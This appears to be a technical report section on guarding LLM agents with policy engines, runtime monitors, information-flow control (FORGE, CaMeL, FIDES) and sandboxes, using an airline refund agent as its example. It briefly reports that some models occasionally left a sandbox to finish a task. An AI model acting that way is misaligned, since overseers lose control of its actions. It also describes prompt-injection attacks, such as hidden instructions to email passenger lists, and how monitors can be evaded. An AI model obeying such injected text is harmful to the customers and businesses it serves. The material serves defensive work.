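| Is the permission redundant? | it allows but a broader permission doesn't | Deleting it would change nothing |
| Does a prohibition cancel it? | it allows and the prohibition doesn't block | The permission has no effect |
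| Did an edit change who gets what? | the old and new policies treat differently | The two versions are equivalent |

AWS gives the example of a refund policy that contradicts itself by requiring a customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member, because its writer used "and" instead of "or". In another example, one policy permits refunds under $100 for Gold members, while another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum members. Each policy looks reasonable alone, but together they prevent Gold members from getting any refunds.

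Comparing two versions of a policy is probably the most useful check in daily work, because people misread edits. In an AWS example, the developer of a photo-sharing service splits a long policy into three shorter ones for readability. The new version has a separate rule against viewing private photos, and the solver shows that this rule stops owners from viewing their own.

These proofs depend on a correct translation from policy to formula. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that subtle mistakes in the translation can make an analysis wrong without causing an error, and that testing alone often misses them. Cedar's developers therefore prove the translation correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Torlak's framework helps them build new analyses that come with such proofs.

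None of this shows that a policy is the right one. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds are "limited to $500 or less", but the policy beneath it requires an amount below 500, so the engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The policy would still pass every check in the table because it contains no contradiction or redundancy. A solver could find the discrepancy by comparing the policy with a second formula that states the requirement, but whoever wrote that formula could make the same mistake. The comparison also couldn't establish whether $500 is a sensible limit for the airline.

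### Rules that need a memory of the run

Cedar evaluates each policy using only the current request and the data sent with it, but some airline rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, the agent must authenticate the customer before it changes anything. For a single fact like this, the login service can record that the customer has logged in, and the program can add that record to every request. This approach gets awkward when a rule depends on the order of several steps or on what the agent has already read.

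Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant to refund whoever sent her money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include both the transaction history and the payment tool, so it would let the agent send any amount to anyone. The agent learns the right recipient and amount only after reading the history. A policy with memory can require the agent to read the history first, then allow payments only to senders and for amounts that appeared in it.

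A runtime monitor is a program that follows a run as it happens and compares the sequence of actions with a specification. The simplest kind is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as actions occur. Two states are enough for "authenticate before any change":

```
             authentication succeeds
start --> A ------------------------> B
         ^ |                         ^ |
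         +-+                         +-+
       lookup                  lookup, change

A = not authenticated      B = authenticated
```

The run starts in state A, where the agent can look things up any number of times. A has no arrow for changes, so the monitor refuses any change the agent requests there. Successful authentication moves the run to state B, where both lookups and changes are allowed. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, however long the conversation is. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider drew a similar automaton for a program that may not send messages after it reads a file.

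The airline still has to define "change" so that it covers every tool that can alter a booking, including a general-purpose "update record" function that nobody thinks of as a refund tool. Schneider gives the same warning about messages, since a program may have many ways to send one. If a second customer takes over the chat, one bit isn't enough, so the monitor should store which customer has authenticated.

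The move from A to B should depend on a confirmation from the login service, not on a message from the agent. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) applies this principle to multi-step projects. Its monitor marks a step as done only when a receipt shows that the step ran, and ignores the agent's own claims to have finished.

### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* is a small language for writing rules that a monitor applies during a run. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a check and an enforcement step. Their main example pauses a bank transfer if the recipient is not a verified family member. An airline could write a similar rule for refunds:

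```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger RefundTicket
check !is_original_card
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that makes the monitor evaluate the rule, in this case a request to pay a refund. The check is a list of predicates that must all hold for the monitor to act. Here, it tests whether the refund is going to a card other than the one that paid for the ticket. If so, the monitor carries out the enforcement step, which pauses the agent until the user confirms.

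A rule's author can choose among four enforcement steps. `stop` ends the action, `invoke_action` runs another action chosen in advance, `user_inspection` waits for a person, and `llm_self_examine` has a language model reconsider. So a rule can use code to decide when a case needs judgment, then leave that judgment to a person or a language model. If it is a person, the author should consider who that will be. The "user" of an airline's agent is the customer, who wants the money. Asking her to confirm protects her if the agent has picked the wrong card, but it doesn't stop the airline from paying her money she isn't owed. To guard against that, the rule would have to ask a member of staff.

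The predicates need the same scrutiny. Wang and colleagues mention `contains_sensitive_info` and `is_fragile_object`, names that can hide a judgment about what counts as sensitive or fragile. An airline could overstate what its code checks by naming a predicate `is_genuine_hardship`, and the tidy syntax would make the mistake harder to notice.

In tests, AgentSpec's rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and kept self-driving software within the law in every scenario. Checking took milliseconds. The tests used lists of known hazards, which favour written rules, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would handle unlisted ones.

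### FORGE

Whether an action is harmful can depend on what led to it. Suppose a customer uploads a PDF containing a hidden instruction to email the passenger list to an outside address. The agent reads the PDF, reads the passenger list, and calls the email tool. Each step could be legitimate in another task, so a rule that checks only the email call would have to either block all outside email or let this message through.

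Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE for such cases. It records messages, tool calls and tool results as points in a graph, and draws a link wherever one may have influenced another. Policies are in Datalog, a logic language that originated in database research. For the airline, the central rules would look roughly like this:

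```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).

Deny(a) :- OutsideEmail(a), Tainted(a), HasPassengerData(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. Because the definition refers to itself, taint spreads along any chain of events. `HasPassengerData` spreads in the same way, starting from the passenger list. The requested email depends on both the PDF and the list, so FORGE blocks it. If the agent had read only the PDF and emailed a summary, the message would be tainted but carry no passenger data, so the rule wouldn't apply.

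FORGE has no access to the model's reasoning, so it treats everything the model read as something that may have shaped its output. This errs on the side of blocking, since under a rule like this one unnecessary links can only lead to more refusals, while a missing link could let a harmful action through. Datalog evaluation always finishes and gives a single answer for a given set of facts, which makes it suitable for a check that has to run before every action.

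Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action the policy denies will take effect, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the monitor receives accurate facts. An agent breaks the first condition if it opens its own network connection outside the software that FORGE monitors.

The simplest test of FORGE resembled the PDF example. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini read a document containing a hidden instruction to send out top-secret files. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent sent the files in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them, and it still completed all five legitimate tasks.

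Another test of FORGE used the τ²-bench airline tasks and three newer models, which had the written policy in their prompts both with and without FORGE. Average success rose from 74.7% without FORGE to 81.5% with it. The gain came from the 33 of 150 task-model combinations in which FORGE blocked at least one action. Success on those rose by 31 percentage points because agents could correct themselves after a refusal. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, a drop that may be due to chance.

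Some of the airline rules in that test depend on what the customer said, such as why she wants to cancel or whether she asked for checked bags. So the monitor must first extract those facts from the conversation, which can involve interpretation.

Another test used a team of five agents that study drug side effects. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying US drug-label data, and an approval counted only for the session that obtained it. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They gave the right answer in every trial, with or without FORGE. FORGE increased the average trial time from 59 to 67 seconds, mainly because blocked agents had to ask for approval and try again. The check itself took a median of less than a millisecond in the airline tests.

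The trade-off was worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data a general assistant reads. All four defences below repeat the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, and three add another measure.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
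| Model picks the permitted tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, rules on where each value came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

Compared with the list of permitted tools, FORGE's more lenient policy stopped about two more attacks per hundred, but the agent completed about eleven fewer ordinary tasks per hundred. That tradeoff could be worthwhile for an agent that can empty a bank account but not for one that books meeting rooms. The tested agent ran on GPT-4o, so the exact rates may not carry over to current models. Some attacks that succeeded against FORGE worked through the agent's final written reply, which the monitor did not check in this test.

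### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider proved a limit on all such systems. He considered monitors that follow the steps of a single run and halt it when the next step would break a rule. These can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. What matters is that every violation becomes definite at a particular step. Let *P* be the set of acceptable runs and σ a run outside it. If *P* is a safety property, then

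σ ∉ *P* ⟹ there is a step *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P* for every continuation τ,

where σ[..*i*] means the first *i* steps of σ. In words, once the run has reached step *i*, nothing that happens afterwards can make it acceptable. A refund on a partly flown ticket fits this definition, because the agent has broken the rule as soon as the payment goes out.

In the proof, the monitor has no information about the future, so it must stop a run that would be unacceptable if it ended now, even if later steps might fix the problem. Any rejection must also come after a finite number of steps. Most gates for agents block a single action and let the run continue instead of halting it. Schneider points out that adding this option doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

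A requirement that something good must eventually happen, such as "the customer eventually gets a reply," is a liveness property, not a safety property. The agent never definitely breaks this rule at any step, because a reply could still come however long the customer has waited. A hijacked agent can exploit this by doing nothing. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that if a malicious message persuades an agent to stop working, their monitor has no forbidden tool call to block.

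If the airline promises a reply within ten minutes, a monitor can detect a violation as soon as the ten minutes are up. Preventing the violation is harder, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the agent. Schneider shows that a halting monitor can enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps but not one counted in seconds. With a limit of 20 steps, the monitor can halt the agent before it takes a twenty-first. The agent then stays within the limit only because it has stopped taking steps, and the customer still has no reply.

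So the airline needs something that can act, such as a timer that passes the conversation to an employee after eight minutes or sends a message saying that someone will call. Zhang and colleagues saw the same limit in their experiments. Their gate refused steps that were blocked or cancelled, but it couldn't make the agent carry out an overlooked step.

### Monitors that edit the run

An edit automaton models a more powerful monitor that can halt a run, suppress an action and let the run continue, or insert an action that the agent never requested. This lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

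To move a customer to a later flight, the agent has to cancel the old ticket and issue a new one, and the airline's rule is that no run may end with only the cancellation done. A monitor that can only halt the run would have to block the cancellation, because the agent might stop immediately afterwards. An edit automaton can hold the cancellation back until the agent requests the new ticket, then release both. If the agent never requests the new ticket, the customer keeps the old one.

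The technique has practical limits. When an agent requests a cancellation, the monitor has to return something truthful, such as "cancellation pending". Holding an action back also fails if the next step depends on its effect, as when credit from the old ticket has to pay for the new one. And somebody has to choose in advance what the monitor will insert, which is easy for a holding message but impossible for the right decision on a hardship claim.

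### Secrets and runs that never happened

A monitor cannot check some rules, however much of the run it records. Suppose the agent must not reveal whether a particular person is on a flight. A customer asks to sit next to Senator Vale, and the agent replies, "I can't help with that." The reply contains no passenger data, but it reveals that she is on board if the agent would answer "nobody by that name is booked" when she isn't.

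To detect the leak, someone has to compare the actual run with a hypothetical one in which only the senator's booking is changed. The agent leaks the secret if the replies differ, but identical replies rule out a leak only for this question. Schneider observes that information flow always depends on what the program would have done in other runs. Computer scientists call a requirement on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. A monitor follows only one run, so it cannot enforce this kind of secrecy exactly.

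A runtime monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages after a file has been read. This prevents the contents from leaking through a message, but it also blocks harmless messages. FORGE's email rule is more selective, though it too will sometimes block a message that reveals nothing. Information can still escape in other ways. Tiffany and colleagues note that a hijacked agent could signal through the timing or order of its permitted calls. An airline that needs more certainty can analyse the agent's surrounding program before it runs, when it can examine all possible runs, or it can keep the passenger list away from the agent.

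## Type systems, data-flow tracking and sandboxes

A policy engine or monitor allows or blocks an action after the agent requests it. An airline can also restrict its agent earlier, making whole classes of action impossible. Type systems limit what a call or program may contain, data-flow tracking limits where data may go, and sandboxes limit what running code can reach.

### Schemas

The simplest restriction is a schema, which describes the form a tool call must have. The airline's schema for refunds might require a 13-digit ticket number, an amount above zero, and a reason from a fixed list. The program around the agent checks every call against the schema and rejects any with a missing field or an unlisted reason.

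Small models make many such errors. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench's customer-service tasks. Its gate stopped 1,702 calls, of which 551 were invalid in form. Nearly all of those came from telecom agents calling tools that belonged to the customer's own device. Another 572 lacked authority, for instance because the customer didn't own the booking or hadn't confirmed the change.

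A schema can't check whether a well-formed call is authorised or whether its values are true. If the list of refund reasons includes "bereavement", the agent can select it for a customer who overslept, and the call will pass.

### Types that stand for permissions

Programmers use types to catch mistakes before a program runs. A compiler, the software that checks code and translates it for the machine, rejects code that multiplies a name by a date. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of check to permissions. Its agent writes short programs in the language Scala instead of calling tools one at a time. Each permission, such as write access to a file, is a value called a capability, and the type of each piece of code lists the capabilities it uses. The compiler rejects code that uses a capability its type doesn't allow.

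Here is how an airline might protect a passenger list with this system:

```
val passengers: Classified[List[Passenger]] = readPassengers(flight)

passengers.map(list => list.count(_.needsWheelchair))    // accepted
passengers.map(list => mail.send(outsideAddress, list))  // rejected
```

`Classified` is a sealed wrapper around the data. Its `map` method runs a function on the contents, but accepts only functions that hold no capabilities. The first call counts wheelchair requests, which requires no capabilities, so the compiler accepts it. The second call needs the email capability, so the compiler rejects it before any of the program runs. The resulting count is also sealed, and only someone with clearance can open it.

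A gate that checks calls one by one might stop a script halfway, after it has changed 40 of 90 bookings. The type check covers the whole script before it runs. Odersky and colleagues report that agents could write code in this form with no significant loss in task performance, while the type system reliably prevented leaks and malicious side effects. A hidden instruction can still influence what the agent writes, but that code has to pass the same compiler. The guarantee depends on the compiler and the tool library being correct, and on forbidding language features that let code discard its type information.

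In *LACUNA* (2026), the agent's code has only the permissions provided by the variables available where it is inserted. The code may use file access to return a file's text, but the compiler rejects code that returns a file reader, because the reader would make that permission available outside the insertion point.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies permissions to the ordinary tools of a coding agent. A permission, written Cap[*e*, φ], covers a call if the tool has effect *e*, such as reading, writing or running a command, and the call's arguments satisfy the condition φ. For the airline, Cap[refund, ticket = T1 and amount ≤ 240] would cover one refund on one ticket. The surrounding program holds these permissions, so nothing the model writes can create a new one.

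### Proofs about the gate

Sankar and colleagues wrote their policies in Lean, the proof-checking language that Cedar's developers also use. They proved once, when building the policy, that the gate allows a call only if the call satisfies the policy's formal meaning, so no proof has to run during a conversation. Their gate also refuses a call whenever a relevant fact is missing or malformed, so such errors don't cause a prohibition to lapse.

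Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids. With it they carried out none, as the design guarantees. Task success was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% when the gate told the agent which rule it had broken, a difference that could be due to chance. When the gate refused calls without naming the rule, success fell to 68.9%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

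Lean could sometimes also find a correction. For 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, a search found a similar call and proved that the policy allowed it. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recorded conversations, so no agent has yet received such a correction.

This proof, like the solver's proofs about Cedar policies, doesn't show that the rules are the right ones. A language model drafted the 45 rules, and people corrected them by hand. The proof also doesn't cover the step that turns a customer's words into a record of consent.

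### Following one account number

An attested field is reliable because the surrounding system wrote it. When an agent copies values from one place to another, they lose that reliability unless something records where each value came from. Data-flow tracking, or information-flow control, keeps that record by attaching a label to each value, similar to how FORGE's rules spread taint from one event to the next.

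Suppose the airline owes Ana $240 for ticket T1. She has closed the card she paid with, so she asks the agent to use "the account number in my email".

1. The agent fetches the email. The surrounding program labels its text "untrusted", because anyone can write to the airline and claim to be Ana.
2. A model extracts the account number. The number inherits the label because it came from the email.
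3. The agent requests a $240 refund to that number. The amount is trusted because it came from the booking database, but the account number is not.
4. The payment tool accepts only a trusted account number, so the program refuses the call.
5. The program shows Ana the number on a screen the agent doesn't control. If she confirms it, the program relabels the number as trusted for this refund and the payment goes out. A match with an account she registered earlier would also do.

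The rule for combining labels is short. Write T for trusted, U for untrusted, and ⊔ for the stricter of two labels. If the program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*), with T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U.

One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted. Labels can track secrecy in the same way by listing who may read each value. When two values are combined, only readers on both lists may read the result. For example, if the refund and fraud teams may read one file, and the fraud and legal teams may read another, only the fraud team may read a summary of both.

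These labels record where a value came from and who may see it, not whether it is correct. The program stops Ana's real account number as it would a thief's. If an employee mistypes a number into a trusted form, the program labels the number as trusted and the payment goes to the wrong account.

Like FORGE, a cautious system assumes that anything the model has read may shape its output, so it labels everything the model writes after reading the email as untrusted. Reading one email would therefore prevent the agent from paying, cancelling or rebooking anything without approval.

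### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. Both build on software developer Simon Willison's proposal to use two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

That separation alone wouldn't protect Ana's refund. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that instructions hidden in an email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, which the privileged model would then use without seeing it. Planting such instructions in data that a model will read is called prompt injection.

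CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, adds tracking. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program before anything untrusted arrives. For Ana, the program might be:

```
email   = get_last_email(customer)
account = query_quarantined_llm("Find the account number", email)
pay_refund(ticket="T1", account=account)
```

A special interpreter runs this program and records which values came from which. Because `account` derives from `email`, the interpreter applies the payment policy before running the last line. The email can change the value of `account`, but it can't add a fourth line to the program.

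According to *NOMOS*, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in its main configuration, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The drop ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations, and successful attacks fell to zero for some models. Willison quotes CaMeL's developers as saying that it doesn't fully solve prompt injection, partly because users must write and maintain the policies and may tire of approving exceptions.

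FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model read untrusted data when it has to. It replaces untrusted results with variable names, such as `#email_0`, which the model can pass to tools without reading the contents. If the model opens a variable, its whole context becomes untrusted and the policy restricts what it can do next.

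Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their own count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but they judged that these attacks had either been blocked or done only what the policy permits. An attack that only distorts the wording of a summary, for example, doesn't break the policy.

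The protection was expensive. These are the shares of ordinary tasks, with no attack, that each agent completed:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across the four settings, the unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks, and FIDES completed 50%. Part of this drop was intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with o1, a stronger OpenAI model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, so the drop would probably be smaller with current models.

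FIDES can also extract a small answer from untrusted text. The quarantined model can answer a question with only "yes" or "no", and the label records that the answer carries one bit. A policy may then let the agent act on the answer, because one bit can't contain an account number or a new instruction. That is reasonable for "does this email ask for a meeting?" but would be dangerous for "does this email prove hardship?", because a dishonest customer needs only a false "yes" to succeed.

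FIDES also doesn't track what someone could infer from the agent's choices, so it wouldn't catch a reply that reveals whether Senator Vale has a booking. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) develops a stronger guarantee that covers such choices. Costa and colleagues considered full protection of this kind too restrictive because it would block almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret.

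### What later work changed

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing completion rates like those above is misleading. Many real agents ask a person before every consequential action, so the unprotected agent's score assumes a great deal of human help. They counted the approvals instead. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 across those it completed. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%.

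Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, adds knowledge of the policies to FIDES, so the model can plan around them. It completed 59.1% of tasks without approvals. With another model, o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but its overall completion rate was lower, at 73.2% compared with 75.7%. Data-flow tracking saves an airline work if a person would otherwise approve every refund, but it reduces the number of tasks completed if the agent would otherwise act alone.

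Companies can now get such tools ready-made. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES is now part of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. The planner writes the whole program in advance, including its branches, and a separate vision model reads the screen.

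In a system with several agents, protecting each agent separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't carry over when one agent hands work to another, because the receiving agent may treat untrusted data as a trusted instruction. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% when the labels were passed along with the data. Agents completed fewer tasks when the labels were passed along, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

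Labels also accumulate. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of random tasks in teams of agents that keep everything they have read. Once an agent read sensitive data, all its later work counted as sensitive, and so did the work of any agent it passed that data to. Direct links between agents slowed the spread, because messages no longer passed through agents that didn't need them. Dividing the work among more agents also helped, but linking every pair takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and someone has to monitor them all. No arrangement stopped the spread completely. The simulation counted affected tool calls, not failed tasks, so it can't show how much real work would be lost, but the results suggest that most such systems will sometimes need to remove a label.

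### Deciding when to lift a label

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two ways of lifting a label. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, for example when Ana confirms her account number. Declassification releases selected secret data.

Code can carry out either step, and can sometimes decide whether to take it. If the number in Ana's email matches an account she registered last year, code can make the decision by comparing the two. But someone first had to decide that a year-old registration is enough evidence for a $240 refund, and whether it is also enough for a $9,000 one.

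Other cases can't be settled by a rule written in advance. Suppose Ana has sent a death certificate with her hardship claim, and a partner airline that operated one of her flights asks why she didn't travel. The certificate is labelled confidential. Sending it to the partner might get her a second refund, or it might expose her family's affairs to a company that only needed to know she had a valid reason. Whether to send it depends on what the partner needs and what Ana would want, and the label doesn't include that information.

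Kolluri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they designed PRUDENTIA. They let the agent ask a person to endorse untrusted data, but left out a general way to declassify secrets because whether a secret should be released often depends on the situation. Instead, a person approves each such action separately.

The scope of an endorsement also matters. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten after one click. This saves the user's attention, but a user who skims the email and misses the seventh task has still approved it. Sankar and colleagues' system uses a much narrower confirmation, which covers one action with its exact details, works once, and lapses if the relevant records change. An airline could reasonably use broad endorsement for seat requests and the narrow kind for payments.

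Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would stop any harmful action the system sent for approval. Their finding that no attack succeeded therefore depends on people reading what they approve.

### Why no program can vet every script

Some agents write and run scripts, which can do far more than a fixed list of tools. An airline might let its agent write a script to correct misspelled names across a thousand bookings. Before the script runs, the airline would want to know whether it will delete a particular record, such as booking 4711.

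No program can answer that correctly for every possible script. Under Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't.

The argument for booking 4711 is short. Suppose a perfect checker existed. Take any program P that has no access to the bookings, and write this script:

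```
run P
delete booking 4711
```

The script deletes the booking if P finishes, and never reaches the second line if P runs forever. The perfect checker's result for the script would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the perfect checker can't exist.

Despite the theorem, a checker can recognise many harmless scripts and many harmful ones, provided it may return "don't know" for the rest. The airline must then decide what to do with the unclassified scripts. The gate built by Sankar and colleagues refuses them. In attack tests on a second benchmark, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it couldn't model, such as general shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Type systems also err towards refusal, since a compiler will typically reject a forbidden deletion even on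 a line that would never run.

It is more practical to run the script under a database login that isn't allowed to delete bookings. As long as the database enforces that restriction, no script run under that login can delete booking 4711, including scripts nobody has read, so the airline doesn't need to predict what the script will do.

### Sandboxes and permission prompts

A sandbox applies this approach to everything the code might touch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that sets the limits in advance:

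- Files: commands can change files only inside the current project's directory.
- Network: connections go through a separate program outside the sandbox, which allows only approved sites and asks the user about new ones.
- Credentials: in the web version, passwords and signing keys stay outside. Another program checks each request to the code repository, for instance that it changes only the permitted branch, and then adds the real credential.

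The operating system enforces the file and network limits, so they also cover any program that a command starts. Anthropic says a sandbox needs both limits, because an agent with open network access could send out private files, and an agent with unrestricted file access could undo the network limit.

The airline could run the name-correction script on a copy of the thousand bookings, without a network connection or the payment password. A faulty script could then ruin only the copy, and staff could compare it with the original before accepting any changes.

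Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Users had been approving roughly 93% of prompts, and Anthropic had seen approval fatigue within weeks. The 84% reduction doesn't establish that people read the remaining prompts more carefully or that fewer harmful commands ran.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance" because someone must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. If the airline's script needs exchange rates, an engineer has to give the sandbox access to the site that publishes them.

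Each opening may allow more than the engineer intended. Anthropic advises treating approval of a site as approval of every function available there. If the airline approves its payment provider's address so the agent can look up a refund's status, the agent may also be able to create payments, unless its credential or another check prevents it. Anthropic found that established isolation software held up well, while a filter it had built itself failed. It also found that isolation can hide the agent from a company's security monitoring. Anthropic's models have occasionally left a sandbox to finish a task, so the boundary needs testing.

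A sandbox suits work that can stay inside it until someone has checked it, such as code or a batch of corrections. It helps less with refunds, because a refund requires money to leave the airline. The airline can block every other route out of the sandbox, but it still has to decide which refunds to allow.

### Permitted actions that are still wrong

Suppose Ana holds two refundable tickets to Lisbon, one for May and one for June. She asks the agent to cancel "the Lisbon trip", meaning May, and it cancels June. The call fits the schema, the agent has permission to cancel her tickets, every value came from a trusted source, and nothing left the sandbox except the cancellation, so none of these checks catches the mistake. Kolluri and colleagues write that data-flow tracking can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but acknowledge that it can't catch a model that misunderstands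 its task.

An attack can also lead an agent to use a trusted value that is wrong. In *NOMOS*'s banking tests, the gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent sent an injected payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy permitted.

An agent can also cause harm through its replies. Sankar and colleagues' gate checks only tool calls, so attacks aimed at the reply can still succeed. In customer-service and travel tests, these attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the gate and 30.2% with it.

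The airline could add a screen that shows Ana the travel date and asks her to confirm it. This would prevent the mistake only if she noticed that the date was in June.

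## Turning written policy into code and testing the result

The airline's policy is written in English, and somebody has to turn it into rules that a gate can run. Programmers can do that by hand, but a language model can draft the rules much faster. Several projects in 2026 measured what goes wrong when a model writes the draft.

### From a sentence to a gate

*NOMOS* describes a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for a gate. Its developers ran it on the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench. It works in four steps:

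1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It picks a condition from a fixed list and names the tools that the rule should guard. It makes five attempts, so that the compiler can later discard rules that only a minority of them produced.
3. Code checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and the values each tool accepts, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
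4. Code writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

People still have to prepare the list of conditions and the code that evaluates each one. For the flown-flight rule, the result looks roughly like this:

```
type:    forbidden
when:    has_flown_segment
guards:  cancel_reservation
source:  "If any portion of the flight has already been flown ..."
```

The gate blocks `cancel_reservation` whenever `has_flown_segment` is true. A precondition instead blocks a tool until its condition becomes true. For example, one precondition blocks six airline tools until the customer has confirmed the action. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so an agent can't unblock a tool by writing that the customer agreed.

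The model proposed 79 airline rules, many of them repeated across the five attempts, and the compiler kept 10. For retail, the model proposed 53 rules and the compiler kept 5.

### Rules that cannot work

Of the proposed rules, 36.7% of those for the airline and 13.2% of those for retail had structural defects. These defective rules named real tools but could not have worked properly.

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
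|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Login tools stay locked until the customer has logged in | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule guards lookups | The customer must approve a flight-status check | 5 | 0 |
| The condition needs a value the tool doesn't take | An insurance condition guards the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing in the system can satisfy the condition | The rule requires a login where no login tool exists | 5 | 0 |
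| The rule covers every tool and the compiler can't narrow it | A compensation rule guards all tools | 11 | 2 |

The login defect came from a retail clause that requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no agent could have got past the start of a conversation. The compiler used a table of which tools can make each condition true to remove those two from the rule, a step that doesn't require interpreting the policy.

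To test the checks, the developers turned them all off and compiled a new batch of proposals. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function. A stronger model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better model may not remove the need for these checks. The login check looks at one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass it and still block each other if each guards a tool the other needs.

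### Rules that run but get the policy wrong

A telecom policy used during development required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that passed every structural check but forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

The developers found the mistake by replaying the rule on recorded conversations from an agent that had worked without a gate. They kept the runs in which the agent had completed its task and counted how many of its calls the rule would have blocked. It would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition also applied to the tool that reactivates a suspended phone line, where it would have blocked none of 44 calls. The condition was therefore wrong only for payment requests, and deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful protection.

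A high refusal rate doesn't always mean the rule is wrong. In successful airline runs, the compiled rules would have refused 31 of 43 flight changes, mostly because the agent had made a second change after a single "yes". Somebody has to read the refused calls to determine whether the rule or the agent's behavior is at fault.

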